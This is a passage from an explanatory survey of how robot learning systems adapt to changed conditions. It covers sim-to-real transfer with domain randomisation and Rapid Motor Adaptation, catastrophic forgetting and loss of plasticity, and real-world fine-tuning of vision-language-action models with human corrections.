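*Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) presents a simpler approach, tested on simulated robots. Many exploration methods stop working after a robot has mastered a task, because the policy has become almost deterministic or the bonuses for familiar states have faded. With this method, the robot explores more when its predicted success rate falls. It has no separate change detector and keeps its old policy as a starting point.

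Suppose a robot places a mug on a rack, and only a range of positions 1 cm wide counts as a success. Someone moves the rack so that this range starts 10 cm from the robot's usual position. If the robot varies its position with a standard deviation of 1 cm, it will practically never succeed. At 3 cm it succeeds about once in 3,300 attempts. The best standard deviation is 10.5 cm, which gives about one success in 43. When the target is far away compared with its width w, the best standard deviation is approximately

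0.24w / success rate

so the robot can set its exploration from its success rate without knowing how far the target has moved. This formula applies to a single action. For longer tasks, Lin and colleagues used a curve with adjustable parameters that also gives more exploration when the expected reward is lower.

The physical conditions changed halfway through four simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, throwing a ball into a basket, catching a ball in a cup, and sliding an object to a target. The proposed method generally recovered fastest, although a method that rewarded learning about the dynamics did equally well at catching the ball. The proposed method also often outperformed a learner that was given the exact time of the change and restarted from scratch. Keeping a partly correct policy may therefore be more useful than even perfect detection of the change.

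A falling reward can also trigger exploration without a prediction. Khamassi and Tzafestas (2016), in *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning*, compared a short-term average of the reward with a long-term one in a simulation of a robot trying to hold a person's attention. When the short-term average fell below the long-term one, the robot varied its actions more. Its score reached the maximum of 10 after each change, but never got much above 6 with the best fixed amount of exploration. A Kalman filter method explored according to its uncertainty, but this kept shrinking with experience. The method eventually averaged the two situations and chose the best action for each half the time.

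Both approaches respond only to a loss of reward, so they would not detect that the pinch had been repaired as long as the side grasp still worked. Neither study used a physical robot. Julian, Swanson and colleagues used a physical robot arm that adapted to a shifted gripper and other real changes, but the researchers introduced each change and started the retraining themselves, so the robot didn't have to detect the changes.

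## Training in simulation, then freezing or continuing to learn, from 2017

A robot that has to discover and relearn every change through its own attempts loses time and wears down its hardware. Simulated attempts take very little time and cause no wear. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged walking robot 1.2 billion time steps of simulated practice in about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. At the real robot's 100 time steps per second, that much practice would take 139 days without a pause.

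The difficulty is that no simulator is exactly right. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes the two worlds as

x(next) = f_sim(x, u, e)  and  x(next) = f_real(x, u)

where x is the state, u is the command and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass and friction. The mismatch between the two results is the *sim-to-real gap*. A learner can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, found that stairs stored as a map of heights had slightly sloping fronts. The simulated robot learned to use the slopes, which real stairs don't have, so the researchers built the stairs from boxes instead.

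### Varying the simulator at random

*Domain randomisation* repeatedly draws random simulator settings and trains the policy to work for all of them, instead of trying to find the one correct e. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, first used it for vision. They trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation". Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics. Their robot arm learned entirely in simulation to push an object to a target, and did about as well on the real task as in simulation.

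Randomisation can make a policy less accurate, as an example with one motor shows. Suppose the command u moves a joint by bu, the target movement is 1, and the simulator draws b evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. A policy with no information about b must send every motor the same command. The command with the smallest average squared miss is the mean of b divided by the mean of b², or 0.92. If the engineer widens the range to between 0.1 and 1.9 to be safe, the best command falls to 0.79. An ordinary motor with b = 1 then misses its target by 21 percent instead of 8. Like the cautious controller of the 1960s, the policy makes smaller movements when the motor's response is more uncertain.

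A policy with memory can do better. If its first command of 0.92 moves the joint by only 0.46, b must be 0.5, and the next command should be 2. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the random variations around it cover the real robot, and often use a recurrent network as the policy.

### Estimating the conditions from half a second of motion

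Kumar and colleagues built this kind of memory into *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (RMA). Their simulator supplied 17 quantities that a real robot can't read directly, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each of 12 motors. One network compressed these into eight numbers, which the walking policy learned to use along with its joint readings. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5, payload from 0 to 6 kg and motor strength from 90 to 110 percent. The simulator drew new conditions about every 2.5 seconds.

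A second network, the *adaptation module*, then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint readings and commands. It can do this because a leg that carries extra weight, or slips on oil, doesn't move as commanded. The researchers trained the module while the policy walked using the module's own poor estimates, so the data included stumbles as well as smooth steps. On the real robot, the weights of both networks stay fixed, while the policy sends commands 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate ten times a second.

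This design avoids the parameter drift of the older adaptive controllers because the module calculates each estimate from scratch, using a short window. The eight numbers also don't have to separate quantities that have the same effect, such as a heavier load and weaker motors when both call for the same commands.

Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with ranges slightly wider than in training and new conditions about once a second:

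| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy for all conditions, with domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Tuning the eight numbers on 40,000 samples from the test conditions | 41.7% |

RMA came within three points of a policy that was given the true environment parameters. The test suited RMA because conditions changed every second, which is too fast for a method that must collect data before it can adapt. If conditions had changed once a month, the last method would have had time to adapt.

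The real robot, a Unitree A1 weighing about 12 kg, crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet in 90 percent of runs. When the robot began to slip, the estimate changed and stayed changed for as long as the floor was slippery. The robot also walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials, although training had included no stairs. But it had no camera, so it could react to a step only after its foot had missed the ground. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes fell at sudden drops or when rocks blocked several of its legs.

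### Learning when to distrust a sensor

A robot that can see a step in front of it can lift its foot in time, but depth sensors can fail outdoors. Snow can leave a stereo camera with no depth reading, a shiny metal floor can look like a trench, and tall grass can look solid. Engineers had therefore often left vision out of outdoor controllers.

Miki and colleagues had a network learn how far to trust the terrain map. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation with perfect information about the terrain. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from noisy data. The student combines its terrain readings l with its memory and the feel of its legs, summarised as m, according to

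belief = g(m) + α × l

where α is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from m. This *gate* does a similar job to the Kalman gain, but it learns from examples when readings are likely to be bad.

The training examples therefore had to include realistic failures. In 60 percent of episodes, the terrain map had ordinary noise. In 30 percent, it had large offsets under each foot, like those that occur when the robot misjudges its position or the ground gives way. In the remaining 10 percent, the noise was so strong that the map was useless. Some errors stayed the same for a whole episode. The robot can detect these through its legs, because a foot lands early or late when the mapped height is wrong.

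In one test, the robot approached a foam block that looked solid. It prepared to step up, sank in, and lowered its estimate of the block's height. It walked into a transparent acrylic block as if the floor were flat, then raised its height estimate when it made contact. With its sensors covered, it hit the first stair but climbed the rest. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet.

Vision helped a lot when it worked. The new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier one without vision began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier controller. The robot, an ANYmal, finished a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, close to a hiking planner's suggested time of 76 minutes for people. It stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a detached shoe refitted.

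The gate doesn't make the robot investigate what it can't see. At a narrow cliff, where the ground beyond the edge is hidden, the policy acts as if the surface continues, and Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off. They suggest that a future version could use an explicit measure of uncertainty and probe doubtful ground with a foot. The robot would then be exploring with fixed weights, because it would act to learn about its surroundings.

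### Walking and handling objects in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this recipe and have extended it. Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning (2026) covers the informed teacher, the uninformed student and RMA. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes one policy that controls a variety of legged and wheeled robots and adapts to each body using a much longer record of its own experience. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a single policy that takes a robot over stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches using only onboard sensors and computing. The robot reached its top speed of 6 metres per second only momentarily, while dropping from a height, so that figure isn't comparable with ANYmal's walking speed.

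According to the newsletter Understanding AI, nearly every company making humanoid robots in 2026 used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach them to walk. The company Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the policy could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

Handling objects is harder, partly because exploration is still difficult in simulation, even though trials are easy to run there. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated hand couldn't learn to hammer a nail when it was rewarded only for success. It learned in 50 hours with extra rewards for intermediate steps, and in about six hours with 25 human demonstrations. The hand trained without demonstrations used an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work in reality, in part because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly.

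Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that enough variety in simulation can overcome the gap. His group generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot motion in 94,200 environments, and the resulting policy could put a real apple on a real plate. But the researchers limited the project to rigid and jointed objects, and they consider tight insertions, cloth, rope and food an open challenge. Deepak Pathak, a co-author of *RMA* who now runs Skild, shared Krishna's optimism, but most of the experts the newsletter interviewed did not.

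### Conditions that the simulator never produced

Suppose the simulator trained the motor policy on values of b from 0.5 to 1.5, and the real motor has b = 3. Training does not determine what the network will do at this value. If it responds as it would to b = 1.5, the strongest motor in training, it commands 0.67, and the joint moves by 2, twice as far as intended. If it has learned the general rule, it commands 0.33 and the joint reaches the target.

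Networks sometimes extrapolate well. RMA trained its policy in simulation with payloads of up to 6 kg, but the real A1 robot carried 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. Each test had only about five trials, however. With the adaptation module off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kg.

Other changes make a frozen policy perform poorly. Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a Unitree Go2 in *SHOES*, which changed the shape, weight and grip of its feet. In simulation, a robot wearing shoes but using a policy trained barefoot moved in the commanded direction at only 67 percent of its barefoot speed, averaged over 24 combinations of speed and direction. With four more unusual kinds of footwear, including skates and Japanese wooden sandals, the robot fell in 55 percent of tests.

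Their remedy keeps the policy's 190,000 original weights frozen and trains 5,600 new ones around them. One new part rescales and shifts the network's hidden features h:

h′ = (1 + 0.5 tanh γ)h + 0.5 tanh β

The other adjusts the final commands. Both γ and β start at zero, so the robot begins with its old behaviour. The formula limits the scaling to between 0.5 and 1.5, much as projection limits the parameters of an adaptive controller. After 30,000 practice steps, or ten minutes at 50 steps per second, the speed score with flat shoes rose to 93.5 percent. With the four stranger kinds, the fall rate dropped to 6 percent. Retraining the whole policy for equally long gave a speed score of 98 percent with these four, compared with 107 percent for the small modules.

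Most of these results come from simulation, with a simulated robot standing in for the real one. In a test on a physical Go2 with flat shoes, the command was to walk backward at 0.30 metres per second. The frozen policy reached 0.10 metres per second and the adapted policy reached 0.25. The main baselines were other ways of training after the shoes went on, so the comparison doesn't show whether a policy with RMA's kind of memory would have needed the extra training.

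Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, correct the simulator instead. They first train a policy and a neural model of the robot's motion side by side. When conditions change, they update the model with a batch of real walking data recorded by the robot, then train the policy inside the corrected model without further trials on the robot. The model's final error is at most the error left from the original training plus the error in capturing the change.

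To reduce the second part, the robot has to move in varied ways. Dai and colleagues therefore collect data with several earlier versions of the policy and with added noise, citing the same principle as persistent excitation. The variation can stay moderate because the retrained policy remains close to the old one. They test the method on a two-legged robot, with a load of 80 percent of its own weight and on an oiled floor, and call its adaptability "competitive" with conventional methods.

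Both projects change the policy's behaviour by training after deployment, and in both an engineer decides when that training starts. A robot that did this alone would need a way to detect changes. It would also have to keep learning through repeated changes, which causes two problems in neural networks.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before, even if the two are compatible. Suppose a gripper sets its force to w₁ + w₂ × wet, where "wet" is 1 for a wet mug and 0 for a dry one. Dry mugs need a force of 1, and the gripper has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It then practises only on wet mugs, which need a force of 2. Every correction changes both weights equally, so they end at 1.5 and 0.5. The gripper now holds wet mugs correctly but squeezes dry ones 50 percent too hard.

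This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 would suit both kinds of mug, but practice on wet mugs alone doesn't favor them. The robot reaches these weights if it mixes some old dry-mug examples into its practice, a method called *experience replay*. The small modules for each type of footwear also avoid forgetting, because the original policy is intact when the engineer removes the shoes and their module. But a person or program then has to select the right module.

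Replay works only if the old examples are still correct. If worn finger pads now require a force of 1.3 for dry mugs, replaying last year's data trains the robot to keep using the old force.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this first with images. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then two others, and so on through thousands of pairs. It reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse. The later pairs were no harder, and the researchers tested the network on each pair right after training, so forgetting can't explain the decline.

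They then trained a simulated ant-like walker with eight joints, using PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also trained RMA's walking policy. They changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. When they kept the friction constant, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the walker failed in every attempt. Even when the environment stays the same, a learner's data change because its behaviour changes.

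At 50 steps per second, a physical robot would reach 3 million steps in 17 hours and 20 million in less than five days. These times are only a rough guide, because RMA trained with PPO for 1.2 billion steps and still produced a good policy. That training took only 15,000 rounds, each using a batch of 80,000 steps, so the number of weight updates may matter more than the amount of experience.

Most units in the failing networks had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. If its weights shift so far that the sum is negative for every input, the output is always 0. A small change in the weights then doesn't change the output, so the learning rule never corrects them.

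Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a few little-used units during training. It tracks the usefulness U of each unit with the same kind of running average as a robot's estimate of a grasp:

U ← 0.99U + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The program occasionally picks the unit with the lowest U, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect at first, so the reset barely disturbs the policy. The program doesn't reset the unit again until it has had time to become useful. In one image experiment, the program replaced one of 512 units about every 200 updates.

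With the resets and a slight pull of all weights towards zero, the walker kept adapting to each new friction with little or no loss. The pull alone also helped, but it made the weights so small that the walker couldn't settle into a good gait. Leakage in adaptive control has a similar drawback.

The remedy could make forgetting worse. U mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that matters only on ice may look useless by the end of summer. Dohare and colleagues didn't test this. In their experiment with a growing set of image classes, they kept training on the old classes to separate plasticity from forgetting.

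### A large pretrained model learning task after task

These networks were small and started from random weights, so large pretrained models may behave differently. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (February 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues taught a vision-language-action model new tasks one at a time. In each group of simulated tasks, the model first learned six together and then four more in sequence, using ten demonstrations of each new task and five saved demonstrations of each old one. On a real Franka arm, it learned four tasks in sequence.

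The study compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model proposes eight short sequences of actions and gets a higher reward for those closer to the demonstration. The forgetting score is the average drop in a task's success rate after the model has learned later tasks. If the model succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time at first, then 80 and 70 percent after learning each of the next two tasks, the score for that task is 15.

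| Tasks | Success just after learning: supervised | Success just after learning: reinforcement | Forgetting: supervised | Forgetting: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 84.8 | 96.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Positions | 82.8 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Goals | 72.8 | 92.4 | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| Long tasks | 61.0 | 74.2 | 17.3 | 12.8 |
| Real arm | 56.3 | 80.0 | 18.3 | 6.1 |

Reinforcement learning reduced forgetting in every group, though only modestly on long tasks. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Supervised fine-tuning still caused a lot of forgetting, even with replay, so catastrophic forgetting remains a problem for large models. Loss of plasticity would hardly show up in four or five rounds of training. Dohare and colleagues write that it "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks". To detect it, Liu and colleagues would have had to train the model on hundreds of tasks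 and compare its progress on the latest ones with a fresh copy's.

The robot also never learned from the consequences of its actions. The reward measured only how closely an action matched a demonstration, so wear on the gripper would not have changed the reward.

### Where the trial and error should happen

*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (Vedder, 2026) argues for simulation. Vedder expects robot models to develop as language models did, first imitating large datasets and then using reinforcement learning to become reliable. He writes that people can't keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task, so it has to practise by itself. He has "a high degree of confidence" in what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means reproducing a real-world problem in a conventional physics simulator, training a policy there, and bringing it back to the real world.

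Dohare and colleagues take the other position. They note that nearly all deep learning systems stop learning when people start using them, although many applications, including control, require adapting to change. They argue that such systems would be much more powerful if they could learn continually. One of the colleagues is Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* Vedder cites in support of his own position. Sutton argued in it that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually outperform the alternatives, and supporters of either position can claim that theirs is such a method.

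The positions are closer than they sound. Vedder's argument is about where a robot should practise, so engineers could still retrain the policy after every change and send out an update. Dai and colleagues' method already works roughly this way, though with a learned simulator. A practical advantage of freezing the policy is that engineers can test it before release and know that the same network will be running a year later.

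Advocates of frozen policies and advocates of continual learning disagree about how often real changes exceed what a frozen policy can handle, and about whether a network can keep relearning for years. Their evidence hardly overlaps, because the successes of frozen policies come mostly from walking tasks over hours or days, and the clearest failures of continual learning come from small networks in simulation.

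A useful test would put three groups of the same robot through dozens of changes over several months, including worn parts, new tools and sensor faults outside the simulated range. The first group would keep a frozen policy with memory, the second would get regular updates from a simulator corrected with field data, and the third would change its weights while working. If the first group recovered from most changes, there would be little reason to risk learning after deployment. If it didn't, the choice between the other two would depend on whether the third group recovered from its fiftieth change as quickly as from its first, could still perform its old tasks, and broke no more hardware than the second.

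## Practising real tasks from a pretrained policy, 2024 to 2026

The earlier task required ten correct choices in a row, each from five actions, and a robot acting at random would take about 19 years to succeed once. A robot that starts with a policy that picks the right action 91 percent of the time succeeds in about 40 percent of attempts, so it usually has its first success within a few minutes. Practice then only has to remove the remaining failures.

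A pretrained policy usually comes from *imitation learning*, in which people steer the robot through a task and a network learns to reproduce their actions. A large vision-language-action model (VLA) has already learned from demonstrations of many tasks, so a few dozen demonstrations of a new task are often enough.

A good starting policy also makes random exploration more harmful. If this robot replaced one action in ten with a random choice, it would be right at only 84 percent of steps, and its success rate would fall from 40 to 18 percent. Recent methods therefore try small variations on what the policy already does, and often rely on a person for larger changes.

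### A person who takes over the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used pretraining only for the network that processes camera images. The part of their system, HIL-SERL, that chooses actions starts untrained, so a person supplies the early successes. For most tasks, training has four steps:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and its verdict becomes the reward.
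2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls motion in three dimensions, and then hands control back.
4. The program trains on equal shares of human demonstrations and practice data. It adds the operator's corrections to both sets, but the robot's own actions only to the second.

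The equal shares keep the demonstrations influential. With 20 demonstrations and 500 practice attempts of the same length, the program uses each demonstration 25 times as often as each attempt.

The researchers compared the result with a policy that only imitated the same amount of human data:

| Task | Practice time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
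| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Grasping and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Practice took about two hours per task on average across the twelve tasks, each trained separately. The robot took 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. An imitating policy tends to copy the operator's pace, while discounting makes a quick success worth more than a slow one.

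The operator can also help too much. Luo and colleagues warn that if long interventions keep ending in success, the program overestimates the value of the situations that preceded them. For example, if the robot repeatedly jams the memory card and the operator always frees it and finishes the job, jams will be followed by success in the data, although the robot can't yet free the card alone. The researchers recommend short, specific corrections that become rarer as the robot improves.

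HIL-SERL does not constrain the policy to stay close to the demonstrations, and its training objective includes a bonus for varied actions. Exploration is limited by the operator and by a low-level controller designed to keep random actions safe when the arm touches something.

Some movements, such as the strike in the Jenga task, are too fast for anyone to correct. The robot still learned to hit the block reliably, with 30 demonstrations and no corrections. A later method, *ReF-HIL* (2026), tries to get more from each correction by using it to shape the estimated values of similar actions. Its tests on a real arm include precision assembly and handling flexible objects.

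### Learning from good and bad attempts

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) started from a much more capable policy, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Its method, RECAP, lets the model practise a task, labels each attempt as a success or failure, and then retrains the model on all the data collected so far.

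A success label alone doesn't show which of the thousands of actions in an attempt helped. RECAP therefore trains a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failure adds a large penalty. The *advantage* of a short sequence of actions is

rewards during the sequence + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take 300 more steps. After 50 steps, or one second, it predicts only 200 more. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the network instead predicts 280 more steps, the advantage is −30.

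The program marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and negative otherwise. It marks every human correction as positive, assuming the operator knows best. The VLA then learns to predict the recorded actions, with the mark as part of its input. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive mark, so the model produces actions like those marked positive in training.

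This makes good actions more frequent but keeps them tied to the old data:

new probability ∝ old probability × (share marked positive)^β

Suppose that the robot pulled a sleeve flat in 70 percent of past attempts and flicked it flat in the other 30 percent, and that the program marked 20 percent of the pulls and 80 percent of the flicks as positive. With β = 1, the usual setting, the robot will now flick 63 percent of the time. With β = 2, it will flick 87 percent of the time. An action that never appeared in the data has an old probability of zero, which stays at zero whatever the value of β. A real network can produce small variations on the recorded movements, but the method does not direct it towards a wholly new one.

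A high β can also push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot move aggressively, so the researchers mainly adjusted the threshold instead. After each round of practice, they retrained from the original pretrained model rather than the latest version, because this helped prevent drift over several rounds. One round was often enough for a large improvement.

They tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Without faster attempts, halving the failure rate can double the successes per hour only if at least two-thirds of attempts failed before practice. If fewer failed, the robot must also have worked faster.

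Speed is also hard to teach through corrections. Amin and colleagues note that operators disrupt the robot's movement when they take over, and that even experts don't give consistent corrections. They used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot actions it would not have found itself, and relied on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements.

### Small edits to a large model's actions

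RECAP collects a batch of attempts before each round of retraining. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) instead updates a VLA repeatedly while it practises. The model first gets 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, enough for it to succeed at least about 40 percent of the time.

Every 0.4 or 0.8 seconds, the VLA proposes eight short sequences of actions. A much smaller network, the *edit policy*, suggests a limited change to each:

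edited action = proposed action + edit, where −β ≤ edit ≤ β

This β limits distance, unlike the exponent in RECAP. A third component estimates the value of each of the 16 sequences, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. To reduce the overestimation common in Q-learning, the program trains ten value networks. When it calculates the value of the next actions, it picks two of the networks at random and uses the lower of their estimates.

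The limit β was 0.05 for delicate tasks, such as inserting a flower into a bottle, and 0.2 for tasks such as flipping a toy egg. If the VLA proposes 0.4 for one component of the hand's velocity, a limit of 0.05 allows anything from 0.35 to 0.45. The limit applies to each command separately, so small changes in the same direction can add up over a movement. The VLA also keeps learning to imitate what the robot did, which can shift the range of allowed commands. If it fully copied an edit of 0.05 in the same direction in each of ten successive rounds, its proposal would move by 0.5.

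An operator could correct the robot during practice, as in HIL-SERL. After an average of 19 minutes of robot data, all eight tasks reached 30 successes in 30 attempts. The model had averaged 20.5 after learning from the demonstrations alone. The researchers ran more comparisons on four of the tasks, with these successes out of 30:

| Method | Egg flip | Cube pick | Pool shot | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
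| Imitating demonstrations | 16 | 22 | 23 | 14 |
| Also imitating corrections | 18 | 26 | 14 | 24 |
| Choosing among the VLA's own actions (DSRL) | 15 | 24 | 25 | 12 |
| HIL-SERL | 13 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| EXPO-FT | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

HIL-SERL did far worse here than in its original tests. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the much wider range of starting positions, which a policy trained from scratch has to learn one by one. With extra practice, HIL-SERL rose to 27 on the cube and 13 on the pool shot. EXPO-FT's developers ran all of these comparisons, so an independent test would be useful.

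The 19 minutes include only the time when the robot was acting, not the additional time for demonstrations, resets and pauses for computation. A perfect score in 240 test attempts does not rule out occasional failures. If the true success rate were 98.8 percent, the robot would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. At that rate, a robot that performs a task 1,000 times a day would fail about 12 times a day.

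In further tests of EXPO-FT, the robot still reached 30 out of 30 without human corrections, but it needed more practice. It also reached 30 out of 30 when the VLA started without pretraining, though again more slowly.

### What a nearby search can miss

Suppose a VLA has learned to grasp a mug by the side and pinches the rim only once in 1,000 attempts. In 100 attempts, it has less than a 10 percent chance of trying the pinch at all. RECAP can make the pinch more common only after it appears in the data. EXPO-FT can move the fingers slightly towards the rim, but if every position between the two grasps fails, its value estimates will not favour moving further. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice had the same limitation.

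The DSRL results in the table fit this explanation. DSRL changes the random numbers from which the VLA generates its actions, so it can only select from behaviour the model already produces. It averaged 19 successes out of 30, compared with 18.8 before practice. EXPO-FT's edits probably account for part of its advantage, but EXPO-FT also updates the VLA and uses human corrections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the edits.

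An operator can demonstrate the rim pinch in one attempt, which is a much larger change than either program would normally make. But the operator has to think of the pinch and be able to perform it through the controls.

Simply making the model explore more widely can destroy what it has learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*) trained a VLA to fold shirts on a real robot. At each update, their program combined the robot's attempts with demonstrations that had similar camera images. It treated all the demonstrated actions as equally good and made them more likely, regardless of the value network's estimates.

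| Training after the first demonstrations | Shirts folded |
|---|---|
| More demonstrations, no reinforcement learning | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning on the robot's attempts alone | 21% |
| The same, with randomly chosen demonstrations | 79% |
| The same, with similar demonstrations | 86% |

Without demonstrations, a single update could give the robot bad habits, and it performed much worse after practice than after imitation. The benefit of choosing similar demonstrations is less certain, because the success rates of 79 and 86 percent differ by only one shirt in 14 trials per model. When the researchers also used the value network to evaluate the demonstrations, training became unstable and the robot folded no shirts.

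A program could also change the method of search. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents built on large language models wrote and revised the learning programs for a two-armed robot, choosing or combining imitation, reinforcement learning and hand-written control code. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics processor in its socket and cutting a zip tie. According to *ENPIRE*, success rates rose faster when the agents had more robots and more computation. An agent that replaces the grasping code can make the robot behave very differently from the old policy, but there is then no assurance that the next attempt will resemble the last.

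### Practising with a delayed model

A large VLA takes time to calculate an action, and the scene can change in the meantime. An object moving at 10 cm per second travels 1.7 cm during a delay of 167 milliseconds, enough to make a precise grasp miss.

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by extending EXPO-FT. While the robot carries out one sequence of actions, the VLA calculates several candidates for the next, using an image that will be out of date by the time the candidates are ready. The edit policy is small enough to respond almost immediately, so it adjusts the candidates using the newest image. The value network then picks one.

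They tested the method on four tasks with moving objects, including taking an object from another robot arm and kicking a ball past a moving defender. The VLA's own delay was about 67 milliseconds, and on three tasks they added another 100 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or slower computer. The robot practised each task for at most ten minutes, with no human corrections.

The average score rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30, or from 42 to 97 percent. Intermediate versions suggest how much each change contributed. Calculating the next actions while the robot moved raised the score from 12.5 to 18 without further practice. Practising with that arrangement raised it to 25, and editing with the latest image raised it to 29. On two tasks, training stopped when the new method reached 30 out of 30, which may slightly inflate its score because a lucky test could end training early.

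The researchers also varied the speed of the arm that passed the object. The new method succeeded nearly every time at every speed they tried, while versions of EXPO-FT without the fast edits got worse as the arm moved faster. This is stronger evidence that the method copes with delay than a high score at one speed would be, because a faster arm carries the object further from where the old image shows it.

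### New positions and unfamiliar objects

Wang and colleagues also tested changes to the task itself. When they put the shirt off-centre, in a position not seen in training, the robot's success rate fell from 86 to 78 percent. On two tasks that also required understanding an instruction, unfamiliar instructions lowered the success rate from 68 to 57 percent and from 64 to 57 percent. They compared the model with other VLAs but not with itself before reinforcement learning, so something other than practice may have made the robot fairly robust.

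In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot improve during use without changing its network weights. They added a memory network that takes in earlier observations, actions and rewards, and adjusts the information the VLA uses to choose actions. This resembles the adaptation module in RMA, but the memory lasts through several attempts and includes whether they succeeded.

To teach the network how to improve from experience, the researchers recorded attempts at a fruit-placing task with increasing help from an operator. The VLA first worked alone, then the operator controlled the first third of each attempt, then two-thirds, and finally almost all of it. Training on these attempts in order taught the network what the next improvement should look like.

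On a real robot arm, the original VLA placed 47 percent of the fruit correctly. With the added network, it placed 42 percent correctly on the first attempt, when the memory was empty, and 62 percent on the fourth. With 45 runs, the gain over the original model could still be due to chance. The researchers also report steady improvement with a red pepper and a metal pot, neither of which was in the training data.

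A second test shows more directly how the memory can guide exploration. The robot had to put a power adapter on "the plate", but there were two, one green and one yellow, and it could tell which was correct only from the reward. Its success rate rose after it had feedback from the first attempt. This is a two-armed bandit with a deterministic reward, so one trial identifies the right plate, whereas detecting a worn gripper would take many more.

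Shi and colleagues mention unfamiliar lighting and camera positions among the problems a robot meets after deployment. But their fruit and plate tests are milder than the halogen lamp and shifted gripper that Julian, Swanson and colleagues used in 2020, so they don't show how well a remembered reward would help when the image is badly lit or the robot's body has changed.

### Learning at work

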